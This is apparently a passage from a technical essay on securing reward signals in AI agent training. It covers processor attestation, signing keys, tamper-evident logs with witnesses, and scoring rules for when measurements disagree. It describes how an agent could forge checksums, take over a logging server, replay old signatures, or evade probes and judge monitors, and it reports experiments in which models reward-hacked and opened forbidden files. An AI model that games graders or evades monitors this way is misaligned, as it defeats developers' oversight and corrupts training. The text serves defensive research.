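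In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how the isolation can fail. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* summarises their attack, which observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD protected environments. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers would have trusted. An attacker could also use the keys to undermine the protection of NVIDIA's AI chips and run AI workloads with no protection.

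Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. AMD's reason, given in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), is that its technology isn't designed to resist physical attacks. That position is coherent, but a verifier who relies on these processors must also trust anyone who can open the server.

Vulnerability to physical attack may be acceptable to a developer protecting a grader from its own agent, because an agent in a container can't attach a device to a memory module. It is a much bigger problem for a regulator checking a laboratory's results, because the laboratory owns the machines. The developer still faces some risk, since using an extracted key takes only software. An agent that found a leaked attestation key could forge reports as easily as the person who extracted it.

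Flaws in the processor's own software are a more direct risk to a training signal. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025. AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, so an attacker could load a malicious version.

### Attested evaluations and training runs

Several recent projects apply attestation to AI systems themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes loading a model, the audit code and the test data into a protected environment, running a safety benchmark there and publishing the attested result in a public registry. Users could then verify that they are interacting with a compliant model.

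*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) divides the evidence into pieces that a grader could use directly. One signature covers a hash of the model's weights and another covers the inputs. A third ties both, along with the system prompt, to the output. Every signature includes a fresh challenge from the verifier. The system hashes the weights only once, at start-up, so later signatures depend on the protected environment to keep the weights unchanged.

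In a training pipeline, such signatures would show that the approved judge, with the approved instructions, gave a particular score to a particular piece of work. This would expose an agent that swapped the judge for a model that gives higher scores, but not one that found a phrase the approved judge always rewards.

Developers who use a cloud provider's model as a judge may not be able to get this evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how AI models are used, Google and Amazon both sell protected environments, but neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested model responses through its API. A developer who needs to prove which model judged an episode would probably have to run that model on its own protected servers.

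Attesting the training itself is harder because there is much more to record. With *Training Witnesses* (2026), a developer marks the function that carries out a training step, and the system sends a proof of the step straight to a verifier because the proofs are too large to keep on the training machine. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each step changes the model, and allows for small harmless differences between runs. It describes hardware attestation as an important but incomplete basis for trust, partly because of attacks like those above. It also describes full cryptographic proofs of training as still requiring too much computation for routine use on large models.

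Some proposals go further but remain untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which a training run starts only after several parties sign their approval, but reports finding no prototype of it.

An attested training step can still use a false reward. If the agent received a score of 1 for building a decoy table, the proof will correctly show that the developer trained it on a score of 1. Attestation is therefore more useful to outsiders checking the developer's claims about training than to a developer checking whether the score was right.

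### Where to keep the key

The worst place for a signing key is a file on a machine where the agent works. A separate signing service is better because the agent can't copy the key, but the agent may still be able to get a false checksum signed. C2PA recommends that a signing service check where each request comes from and accept only expected types of statement. For the import task, the service should accept requests only from the checksum program and sign only checksums in a fixed format.

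Putting the signing key in dedicated hardware, as close as possible to the point of measurement, leaves fewer places to insert false data. For a physical sensor, this means inside the casing, which can have a seal that shows whether someone has opened it. A database has no physical point of measurement, so the best option is probably an attested program that reads the table directly and has exclusive use of a key in the processor's protected area.

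C2PA's conformance programme lets a checker take account of these differences. It has two security levels, and the signing certificate records which one applies. The higher level requires stronger protection backed by hardware, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A developer could similarly have the grader reject readings signed with a key stored only in software.

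Each sensor should also have its own key. If the database and the receiving service share one, someone who steals it can forge both measurements, and revoking it disables both.

### Replay and omission

Without a challenge, the agent could submit a signed checksum from an earlier, successful episode. Sending a random number as the challenge prevents this because the old signature contains a different number. The grader can also tell when the sensor signed without relying on the sensor's clock. If the grader sends a challenge at 14:00:00 and receives the reply at 14:00:03, the sensor signed within those three seconds. The sensor may have taken the reading before the challenge arrived, so the attested program should start reading only after it arrives.

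The agent might still put correct data in the table just before the reading and remove it afterwards. Unpredictable challenges make this risky. If the table is damaged for a fifth of the time and the grader issues ten challenges at random moments, the probability that at least one occurs while the table is damaged is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. The calculation fails if the agent learns of a challenge early enough to swap the tables before the program reads them.

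Numbering readings with a counter exposes omissions, but a check for gaps misses readings withheld from the end. Suppose the sensor takes 12 readings and the agent withholds the last two. The grader receives numbers 1 to 10 and finds no gap. If it then sends the sensor a closing challenge, the reply will be numbered 13, revealing that two readings are missing. The counter must be stored where the agent can't reset it, and it must keep its value through a restart, or the agent could reset it by crashing the sensor.

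A counter can't reveal a reading that the sensor never took, so the grader should decide when readings happen and how many it requires. An agent that blocks the sensor then gets no reward.

### Revoking a key

The Nikon episode suggests that graders should check whether the sensor's certificate has been revoked every time they verify a signature, and reject the signature if the lookup fails. The certificate should also expire quickly, perhaps at the end of each day, so that a sensor that doesn't receive notice of the revocation can't keep signing for long.

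Revoking a certificate invalidates fewer good signatures if the developer knows when the problem began. C2PA allows revocation by time-stamp, which can leave earlier signatures valid. This works only if nobody can replace the time-stamps. C2PA warns that an attacker could strip a time-stamp and add a later one, and suggests signing the content together with the original time-stamp. If a certificate can't be revoked, the only remedy may be to stop trusting the authority that issued it, which also invalidates the signatures of everyone else who relies on that authority.

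Revoking a key doesn't undo the rewards based on readings it signed. If the developer learns after episode 4,000 that someone copied the key around episode 2,500, up to 1,500 suspect scores have already changed the agent. The safest remedy is to retrain the agent from a copy saved before episode 2,500. The developer therefore needs to save copies of the agent at regular intervals and keep a reliable record of which readings led to which scores.

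## Keeping a record that cannot be altered unnoticed

To work out which scores depended on a copied key, a developer needs a record that nobody has edited. Signatures protect each reading separately, so they don't reveal when an entry has been deleted. An *append-only log* accepts new entries and is designed so that a later check will detect if anyone has changed or removed an old one.

### Chaining the entries

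The simplest version is a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each entry $e_i$ also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

If someone changes entry 3 of 1,000, $h_3$ changes and so does every later hash. An agent that can write to the file can also recompute those hashes in a fraction of a second, so the developer has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write. The developer can then detect a change to any entry by recomputing the hashes from the file and comparing the last one with that copy.

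*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that contacts a trusted computer only occasionally. For each entry $j$, the machine uses a secret key $A_j$ to compute a code from the hash chain, and attaches the code to the entry. It then computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$. The trusted computer knows $A_0$, so it can derive every later key and check every code.

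An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds $A_{501}$. Nobody knows how to run $H$ backwards, so the attacker can't compute the earlier keys or forge the codes on earlier entries. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will notice the next time the two machines communicate.

Entries written after the break-in have no such protection. Schneier and Kelsey say an attacker could leave the old entries alone and continue the log with false ones. If the import agent steals an administrator password and uses it to take over the logging machine, the log will contain evidence of this only if the machine recorded the theft before the takeover.

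### A tree with four entries

A chain is slow to check because comparing an early entry with the latest hash requires every entry after it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, is left.

Suppose the log holds four entries from one episode of the import task: a row count of 10,000 ($e_0$), a correct checksum ($e_1$), a count of 9,700 lines in the receiving service's log ($e_2$) and a score of 0 ($e_3$).

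```
            root = H(1, g, h)
            /               \
     g = H(1, a, b)     h = H(1, c, d)
      /        \          /        \
 a = H(0,e0) b = H(0,e1) c = H(0,e2) d = H(0,e3)
```

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines this tree for public logs. The 0 marks the hash of an entry and the 1 marks the hash of a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. A reader who knows the root and wants to check $e_2$ needs only $d$ and $g$ from the log. The reader computes $c$ from $e_2$, then $h$ from $c$ and $d$, and finally the root from $g$ and $h$. If someone has changed the 9,700 lines to 10,000, the result won't match the root unless they have also broken the hash function.

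The proof has two hashes because the tree has two levels above the entries. Each doubling of the log adds one level, so the proof for a log of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries has 20 hashes. Each hash is 32 bytes, so that proof takes up 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the log published a root after three entries. The third entry had no partner yet, so that root was $H(1, g, c)$. To prove that the four-entry log extends it, the log supplies $c$, $d$ and $g$. The reader checks two equations:

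$$\text{old root} = H(1, g, c), \qquad \text{new root} = H\big(1, g, H(1, c, d)\big).$$

The same $g$ and $c$ appear in both, so the first three entries can't have changed. For about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

### Two histories and the witnesses who compare them

These proofs only connect a log to a root, and whoever runs the log can keep two trees. If the agent took over the log's server, it could show the training process a tree with 10,000 lines and a score of 1, and show an auditor the original. Every proof in both trees would be valid, so the training process and the auditor could detect the deception only by comparing roots.

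A *witness* is an independent service that routinely makes this comparison. In Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the log sends each witness a signed summary of its current size and root, along with a consistency proof. The witness stores only the last summary it accepted. If the proof connects that summary to the new one, the witness adds its signature and the time. Readers reject any summary without enough witness signatures.

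How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. With $n$ witnesses, any two groups of $q$ have at least $2q-n$ members in common. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so the log can get $q$ signatures for both only if every shared member is dishonest. With at most $f$ dishonest witnesses, readers are safe if

$$2q - n > f.$$

Valsorda's demonstration requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two pairs of witnesses may have only one witness in common, so if that one is dishonest, the log can show two histories. This is a real weakness because Geomys, which runs the log, also runs one of the witnesses. Requiring three signatures out of four would allow for one dishonest witness. Four is also the number of generals needed to cope with one traitor in the Byzantine generals problem.

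The formula counts dishonest witnesses, and witnesses under common control can all become dishonest at once. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports a network of 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world, but a single team, Google's TrustFabric, operates it. The post therefore calls for more independent organisations as well as more witnesses.

### Certificate Transparency

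Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the web. A browser opening a secure site relies on a certificate, in which a certification authority states which key belongs to the site. An authority that makes a mistake or suffers a break-in may issue a certificate for a bank's site to someone else. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for ones it never requested. The logs don't prevent such certificates from being issued.

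The log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, which is a promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed delay. If the log breaks this promise, the signed timestamp proves it. Programs called monitors download the new entries and check that each signed summary is consistent with the last. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a wrongly issued certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before auditors can see it, because the log may also serve a summary that is already that old. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the delay to one minute for the newest type of log, so the maximum for those logs is two minutes.

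RFC 9162 is an experimental standard. Chrome's current rules instead accept logs that follow its predecessor, RFC 6962, or a newer, increasingly common design called static-ct-api. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to shut down its RFC 6962 logs in February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

RFC 9162 doesn't solve the problem of two histories. Laurie and colleagues say that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party until better mechanisms exist. Chrome reduces the risk by spreading that trust across logs and operators. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from at least two logs, or three for certificates that last more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two different operators between them. Google also tests whether each log looks the same from every point of view. But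 logs, like sensors, can share weaknesses. Hardenize has pointed out that most of them run the same software, so one serious flaw could affect several.

The inconsistencies that Transparency.dev lists from 2016 and 2020 came from configuration mistakes. In 2016, an operator reused a live log's key for a test log, and in 2020, an operator connected a test log to a live database. A developer could easily make either mistake by copying a training set-up for a quick experiment. Each log should therefore have its own key, and the software should prevent two programs from writing to the same log.

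Mistakes are also hard to repair. IPng, which runs several public logs, retired one in September 2025 because a software bug had put incorrect data in two places in its tree. Correcting the data in place would change the root, and readers could not distinguish the correction from tampering. In a training log, the developer should leave a wrong entry where it is and add a new one that corrects it.

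### False entries and missing entries

Like a stored hash, an append-only log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Witnesses can't catch the false ones because they never examine the entries' contents. Valsorda adds that a log is useless if nobody monitors it. In training, the grader is responsible for that monitoring.

The log also can't reveal anything that nobody recorded. It would have exposed changes like those later made to the Moscow laboratory's database in the Russian doping case, but not a result that the laboratory had never entered.

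Certificate Transparency relies on a rule outside the log to prevent missing entries. Chrome rejects certificates that don't have enough signed timestamps from logs, which gives site owners a reason to want theirs logged. DigiCert, another certification authority, says that Chrome's programme for authorities now requires them to log every certificate, and that customers have been unable to opt out since June 2026. A grader can apply a similar rule by giving no reward for work that left no record.

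### Recording actions before they take effect

*Signed RL Environments*, which Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs published in November 2026, applies this rule to everything an agent does. The agent can act only through recorded paths:

- Its commands go through a program outside its container.
- Its web requests go to a proxy that forwards nothing but can answer as though it had.
- It can change the task's services only through their normal interfaces, and the services keep their own audit logs.

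A packet filter blocks all other network traffic. A separate signer, whose key the agent can't reach, signs each command before it runs and each request before the proxy answers. If the proxy can't get a signature, it refuses the request. So if an agent uses a command to attack the record, the signer has already recorded that command.

File access is an exception. When the agent opens a file the task puts off limits, the operating system reports it and the signer signs the report. At the end of the episode, the system adds the final state of the services and their audit logs to the signed record.

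A grader with no network access then computes the reward from this record, which includes the final state. It checks each requirement separately and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent met all of them. It never reads the agent's transcript, and it detects forbidden actions by their effects, because an agent can reword a command without changing the command's effect. Anyone with a copy of the record can recompute the reward.

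For the import task, such a record could expose an agent that copied the 10,000 customers across by hand.

### Testing the grader with scripted cheats

Before releasing a task, Ghosh tests its grader, which must give honest solutions a score of 1 and scripted cheats a score of 0. The three released tasks share 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. Most of the cheats complete the task correctly but add one violation, so only that violation can explain the lost reward. For example, one prints a fake summary of test results, and another tries to kill the program that watches the forbidden files.

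The graders passed, but only after several repairs. In one early version, a cheat scored 1 by storing a secret backwards in a start-up script. Ghosh changed the grader and kept the cheat as a permanent test. Keeping such tests is a good habit, though passing them shows only that a grader resists the cheats someone has thought of. Ghosh also reports 127 episodes in which Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader rewarded. Those episodes covered eight tasks, only one of which is public, and Ghosh warns that an agent trained against the graders might find flaws that ordinary episodes don't reveal.

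In one of the released tasks, the agent must replace a billing service's leaked key everywhere without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Opening the file doesn't change the final state, so a grader that reads only the final state would miss it. Ghosh ran three Claude models on this task for eight episodes each, and they opened the file in 11 of the 24 episodes: seven with Haiku 5.5, three with Sonnet 5.5 and one with Opus 5.5.

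According to the signed records, the agents opened the file while searching the whole project for remaining copies of the leaked key. Some filtered the file out of the search results, but only after the search had opened it. A person reading the transcript would have seen an agent carefully checking its work.

Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions that restated the rule at the point where the agents do this search, listed the files they could search and said that filtering the results made no difference. In another 24 episodes, no agent opened the file. If the paragraph had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 experiments.

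However, each model had just eight episodes per condition, so only Haiku's drop from seven to none is statistically clear by itself. The experiment also covers a single task and can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the clearer wording. Ghosh's company has a commercial interest in the method. It gives away the code and the three tasks but licenses eighteen more to companies. Ghosh has published the scores for each episode, so readers can at least check the results for the released tasks.

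The record covers only what the system watches. For example, the proxy can detect a secret in several common encodings but would let an encrypted one through. Recording everything also requires three extra containers for each episode and makes each action wait for a signature.

### Setting up a log for training

A developer who only needs protection from the agent can keep the log on a separate machine. At least one witness should run under a different administrator account, in case the agent breaks into that machine. This isn't enough to convince an outsider such as a regulator, because whoever runs Ghosh's environment also creates the signing keys. The regulator could not rule out that the developer had signed a second, more flattering record. Witnesses outside the company would make that deception much harder, provided they receive summaries during training. They need only the log's size,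 its roots and the consistency proofs, so the developer doesn't have to show them the entries.

Someone who controls the log can rewrite new entries unnoticed until the next summary is published. If the log publishes a summary every hour and an episode takes ten minutes, an agent that breaks in could change the records of several finished episodes. Schneier and Kelsey suggest setting the interval between summaries according to how often one expects a break-in. For training, it makes sense to publish a summary at the end of every episode and to compute the reward only once the witnesses have signed it. In Valsorda's system, collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

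The grader also has to check that the summary is recent. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, so whoever ran the log could have hidden new entries by serving an old summary. The grader can compare the times on the witnesses' signatures with the time the episode ended.

The developer should decide before training what counts as a gap. A missing sequence number is an obvious one, and so is an action that appears in a service's own log but not in the signed record. Ghosh's grader checks the proxy's log for such actions. Schneier and Kelsey add an opening entry that the trusted computer must confirm. Without it, an attacker could delete the whole log and claim that it had never started. They also add a closing entry that only the current key can authenticate, so that a reader can tell whether a log that stops early is complete.

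Scoring any episode with a gap as 0, as Ghosh's grader does, is safer than leaving it out of training, which would let an agent that was about to fail avoid the low score by causing a gap. But gaps also occur without tampering, often enough to plan for. In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, Blevins (2025) reported that an overloaded database had apparently lost entries from a public log, and recommended retiring the log. Another certification authority, Certainly, found that 5,868 certificates from a test in April 2026 lacked some or all of their internal audit entries. In the incident report *Certainly*, djeffery attributes the missing entries to a logging channel that could not keep up with about 300 certificates a second.

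A training run with thousands of simultaneous episodes could overload its log in the same way. If the log loses one action in a thousand, an honest episode with 10 actions has about a 1% chance of losing its reward, and one with 100 actions has almost a 10% chance. Training would then push the agent to do less work, including less checking of its own repair. Making each action wait until the log has stored it prevents these losses, but slows episodes when the log is busy.

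## Setting the reward when measurements disagree

Readings may conflict even if they all reach the grader unaltered and the record of them has no gaps. If only the receiving service's log has fewer than 10,000 lines, the agent may have forged the other two measurements, or the log may have been overloaded and lost some lines. The grader has to score the episode without determining which happened.

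### Six ways to score a disagreement

If three independent sensors each err in 1% of honest episodes, at least one errs in $1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$ of them. All three almost never err together, so the sensors disagree in about 3% of honest episodes, or 150 out of 5,000. The table shows how these false alarms affect the reward under six rules, and how many commands an agent needs to forge a full score under each. The command counts use the earlier invented figures of 10 for the tests, 40 for the database and 200 for the log.

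| Rule | Score if two of three measurements pass | Commands for a full score | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the measurements | 2/3 | 250, but 10 earn a third and 50 earn two thirds | Correct repairs lose 1% of their reward |
| Follow the majority | 1 | 50 | Correct repairs lose 0.03% |
| Pay only if all pass | 0 | 250 | Correct repairs lose 3% |
| Also subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for disagreement | $-\lambda$ | 250 | Correct repairs lose $3\% \times (1+\lambda)$ |
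| Drop the episode from training | None | 250 | Training loses 3% of its episodes |
| Stop and investigate | Depends on the findings | 250 | Someone examines 150 episodes |

Averaging the measurements rewards partial tampering. Suppose an honest repair attempt succeeds 5% of the time and passes none of the three measurements when it fails, while the agent can forge one of them, the tests, every time. Honest work then earns an average reward of 0.05 per attempt, and forging the tests earns 0.33. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same problem with several scoring models that disagree, where an agent trained on their average score quickly finds responses that fool some of them.

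Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Multi-Reward Hacking* for two pass-or-fail rewards, one easier to earn than the other. In their simplified model, any rule that treats the two alike and gives credit for either one alone eventually trains the agent to pursue the easy one, even if the agent starts out favouring the hard one. They also trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for short ones. When they added the two rewards, the model solved 22% of problems within four tries. When they rewarded brevity only if the answer was correct, it solved 58%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

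Nobody tampered in that experiment, but forging a test would earn the same easy reward. A developer who wants to give partial credit in the import task could reward passing tests only when the log, the hardest measurement to forge, is also right.

If the reward follows a majority vote of three measurements, the agent learns to forge the two that are easiest to forge. Dropping disputed episodes from training treats failed tampering better than failed work, as does dropping episodes with gaps in the log. An honest repair that fails gets a reward of 0, while a failed tampering attempt has no effect on training because its episode is dropped.

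### Calculating the penalty

Suppose an agent can either work honestly, succeeding with probability $h = 0.05$, or tamper, fooling all three sensors with probability $p = 0.125$. Any failed tampering attempt shows up as a disagreement. If the grader pays only when all three measurements pass, tampering earns 0.125 on average and honest work 0.05, so tampering is still the better choice. With a penalty $\lambda$ for disagreement, honest work is better if

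$$p - (1-p)\lambda < h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > \frac{p-h}{1-p}.$$

Here the penalty must exceed $0.075/0.875$, or about 0.09. If tampering works nine times in ten, it must exceed $0.85/0.1 = 8.5$.

False alarms raise the required penalty further. Let $d = 0.03$ be the probability that the sensors disagree in an honest episode, whether or not the repair succeeds, and assume that ordinary sensor errors don't affect forged readings. The condition becomes

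$$\lambda > \frac{p - h(1-d)}{1-p-d}.$$

The penalty needed is still about 0.09 for $p = 0.125$, but it is about 12 for $p = 0.9$. At that penalty, honest work earns roughly −0.3 per attempt. Once $p$ reaches 0.97, no penalty is large enough, because tampering causes no more disagreements than honest work does.

A designer can also raise $h$ by choosing easier tasks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without monitoring, the model learned to cheat in every training run on hard problems, of which it initially solved 20%, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%.

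### Why training differs from a single act

The calculation above applies to an agent that decides once whether to tamper. Training instead samples many attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If 16 attempts tamper and each succeeds with probability 0.125, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.875^{16} \approx 0.88$.

A common training method called GRPO compares attempts at the same task with each other. It gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the *advantage*

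$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of 16 tampering attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Training therefore reinforces each success seven times as strongly as it discourages each failure.

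If each failure scores −8.5 instead of 0, the advantages are still exactly 2.65 and −0.38, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain honest attempts as well as tampering ones.

Reinforcing successes also changes $p$. A value of 0.125 might mean that every method of tampering works one time in eight, or that one method in eight works every time. In the second case, 16 attempts will probably find a method that always works. No penalty for disagreement can discourage that method, since it never causes one.

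*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same programming loophole, shows that a few undetected attempts can be enough for a model to learn to cheat. In one run, a simulated detector with 90% accuracy penalised cheating. About 50 steps into training, it missed a few cheating attempts, which raised the average reward for cheating. By the end of the run, the model cheated often.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

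Penalizing disagreement between measurements discourages tampering that makes them disagree, but it doesn't reduce the reward for tampering with all of them so that they agree. The penalty may therefore select for tampering that nobody can detect.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument about misaligned AI systems, ones whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned system. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who uses the test only at the end, discarding systems that fail and trying another method, gets an aligned system with probability

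$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

If the developer instead penalises the system during training for failing the test, the probability is probably still about 10%, because a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the post presents the 10% figure as a judgement about how training would go.

The argument depends on evasion being easy. In the import example, an agent that has forged two measurements with 50 commands needs another 200 to forge the log, so going from partial to complete tampering takes much more work. It would take little extra work if one password opened all three sensors.

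Keeping a test out of training has drawbacks too. The developer has to train another system after each failure, and a weak test achieves little. If only 1% of training methods produce aligned systems, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then passing raises the probability that a system is aligned from 1% to about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment. A developer therefore has to decide whether to train on each one or keep it for testing.

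Wong and colleagues' experiments support both sides. They penalised attempts flagged by a detector, which was either a language model acting as judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. With the judge, cheating responses more often included text that made them look legitimate. With the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing blind spots, then changed its internal activity so that the probe gave cheating lower scores.

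Simulated detectors that made mistakes at random worked as well or better, even when they were less accurate, because the model had no pattern to exploit. With one that was 90% accurate, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The penalty calculation describes this situation, but the real detectors made systematic errors, so the model became more likely to escape them as it learned.

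Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they were also associated, though less strongly, with evasion of the probe. In the most severe set-up, the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness. In 40% of runs with this set-up, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers. A penalty of 8.5 or 12 could therefore do considerable damage.

### Dropping episodes and holding checks in reserve

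Dropping flagged attempts stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection by the probe, though some runs still cheated in ways the probe missed. With the judge, dropping had no benefit over penalties. *Steering RL Training* found that even with a perfect detector, the cheating rate was 0.9% when the developer dropped flagged attempts, compared with almost none under a penalty. The model kept redefining the test function in attempts that also solved the problem, and the detector didn't flag these.

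Imperfect detectors widened the difference between dropping flagged attempts and penalising them. Cheating rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged attempts and in one that penalised them. In one of the four, the detector eventually removed more than half of all attempts, so the few cheating attempts it missed had more influence on training. But penalties harmed the model's programming ability slightly more than dropping did. The study used only three runs per condition.

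Dropping disputed scores may be more useful when the judges disagree about quality and nobody is tampering. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions using two language models as judges. The model scored 0.296 and 0.338 on a health benchmark when trained with each judge alone, and 0.307 when trained on the plain average of their scores. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the 0.307 to 0.347. The best version, which used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to confident scores, reached 0.364.

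The best threshold was hard to predict. On a subset of the questions, the model scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The fall at 2% and rise at 5% suggest that some of this variation comes from chance differences between training runs. Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times on science questions, and the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

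They also warn that this filter could remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. This objection is serious for tampering because, when an agent has forged two of three measurements, the one that disagrees is the true one, and dropping the episode discards it.

Holding a check in reserve works only if evading the other checks doesn't also defeat it. Wong and colleagues tested this with three judges that weren't used in training. The judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy on the trained models' responses, and the other three lost 30–34%. These figures come from three runs and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a second language model is a poor reserve check. For the import task, comparing a sample of customer records by hand would be better.

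### Errors that slow learning and errors that stop it

The choice of rule also determines which mistakes the grader makes. Rewarding a repair only if all measurements pass mostly produces false negatives, where a correct repair gets no reward. A majority vote produces fewer of these but rewards a failed repair whenever two sensors make the same mistake.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Randomly passing 20% of wrong answers, or failing 50% of right ones, only slowed learning. A grader that consistently rejected one common format also only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even rejecting every answer in English caused only a longer delay, during which one model switched to Chinese.

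Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the grader accepted answers that were only close to correct, it soon passed nearly everything, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include the word but still mostly calculated correctly, so their performance levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

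The grader's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse because the grader pushed them consistently in one direction.

These results support giving reward only if all measurements pass. A random 3% loss of reward should barely slow learning. A developer should still look for patterns in the false alarms, since an agent will learn to avoid whatever triggers them. If the grader rejects every attempt at one kind of task, the reward gives the agent no information about how to do it.

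Comparing attempts within a group doesn't necessarily average out the grader's errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors within a group. By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight answers count as only $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent ones. Answers to the same problem often share a format that the grader misreads, though some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem. The practical effect may be smaller than this estimate implies, because when Xin scored the same answers with four versions of a rule-based grader, switching between any two changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

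### When to stop and investigate

The rate of disagreement can show when something has changed. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 1,000 honest episodes should produce about 30 disagreements and rarely more than 45. If the count rises well above that, the developer can pause training, identify the tasks the disputed episodes share and repair the weakness before the agent learns to exploit it fully. Repairing the weakness removes the reward for tampering without training the agent to evade a detector.

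If the measurements later disagree less often, the change is harder to interpret, because the agent may have either stopped tampering or learned to forge all three. Investigators therefore need to check some of the episodes in which every measurement passed.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no analysis of the training record alone can replace such checks. The grader gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong, so the record is the same in both cases. They also show that wrong answers that the grader accepts can reinforce themselves, because each one's influence on training grows with their share of accepted answers. In one simulation, correctness improved when wrong answers started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

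In Moya and colleagues' main experiment, a small language model replaced the digits in a sequence, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that made this weakness easy to exploit. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of the model's answers were correct. They then audited a random quarter of accepted answers during training and used the errors they found to correct the updates. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

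Egashira and colleagues also found that using an error-free grader at some steps helps. One step in ten was enough to mostly rescue the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required one step in two.

Both experiments trained the model on the results of the accurate checks. These checks revealed the true answer, so the model could satisfy them only by being right. The advice to hold checks in reserve applies to fallible audits, because training on one would give the agent another detector to evade.

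For the import task, the developer could examine the roughly 150 disputed episodes and 150 random episodes in which all three measurements passed. BenchShield's full check costs $5 to $10 per run, so checking these 300 or so episodes would cost about $1,500 to $3,000. If the agent had forged all three measurements in 2% of the passing episodes, the random sample would include at least one forged episode with probability $1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$, though the investigator would still have to recognise the forgery.

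## Testing the design and estimating the cost of tampering

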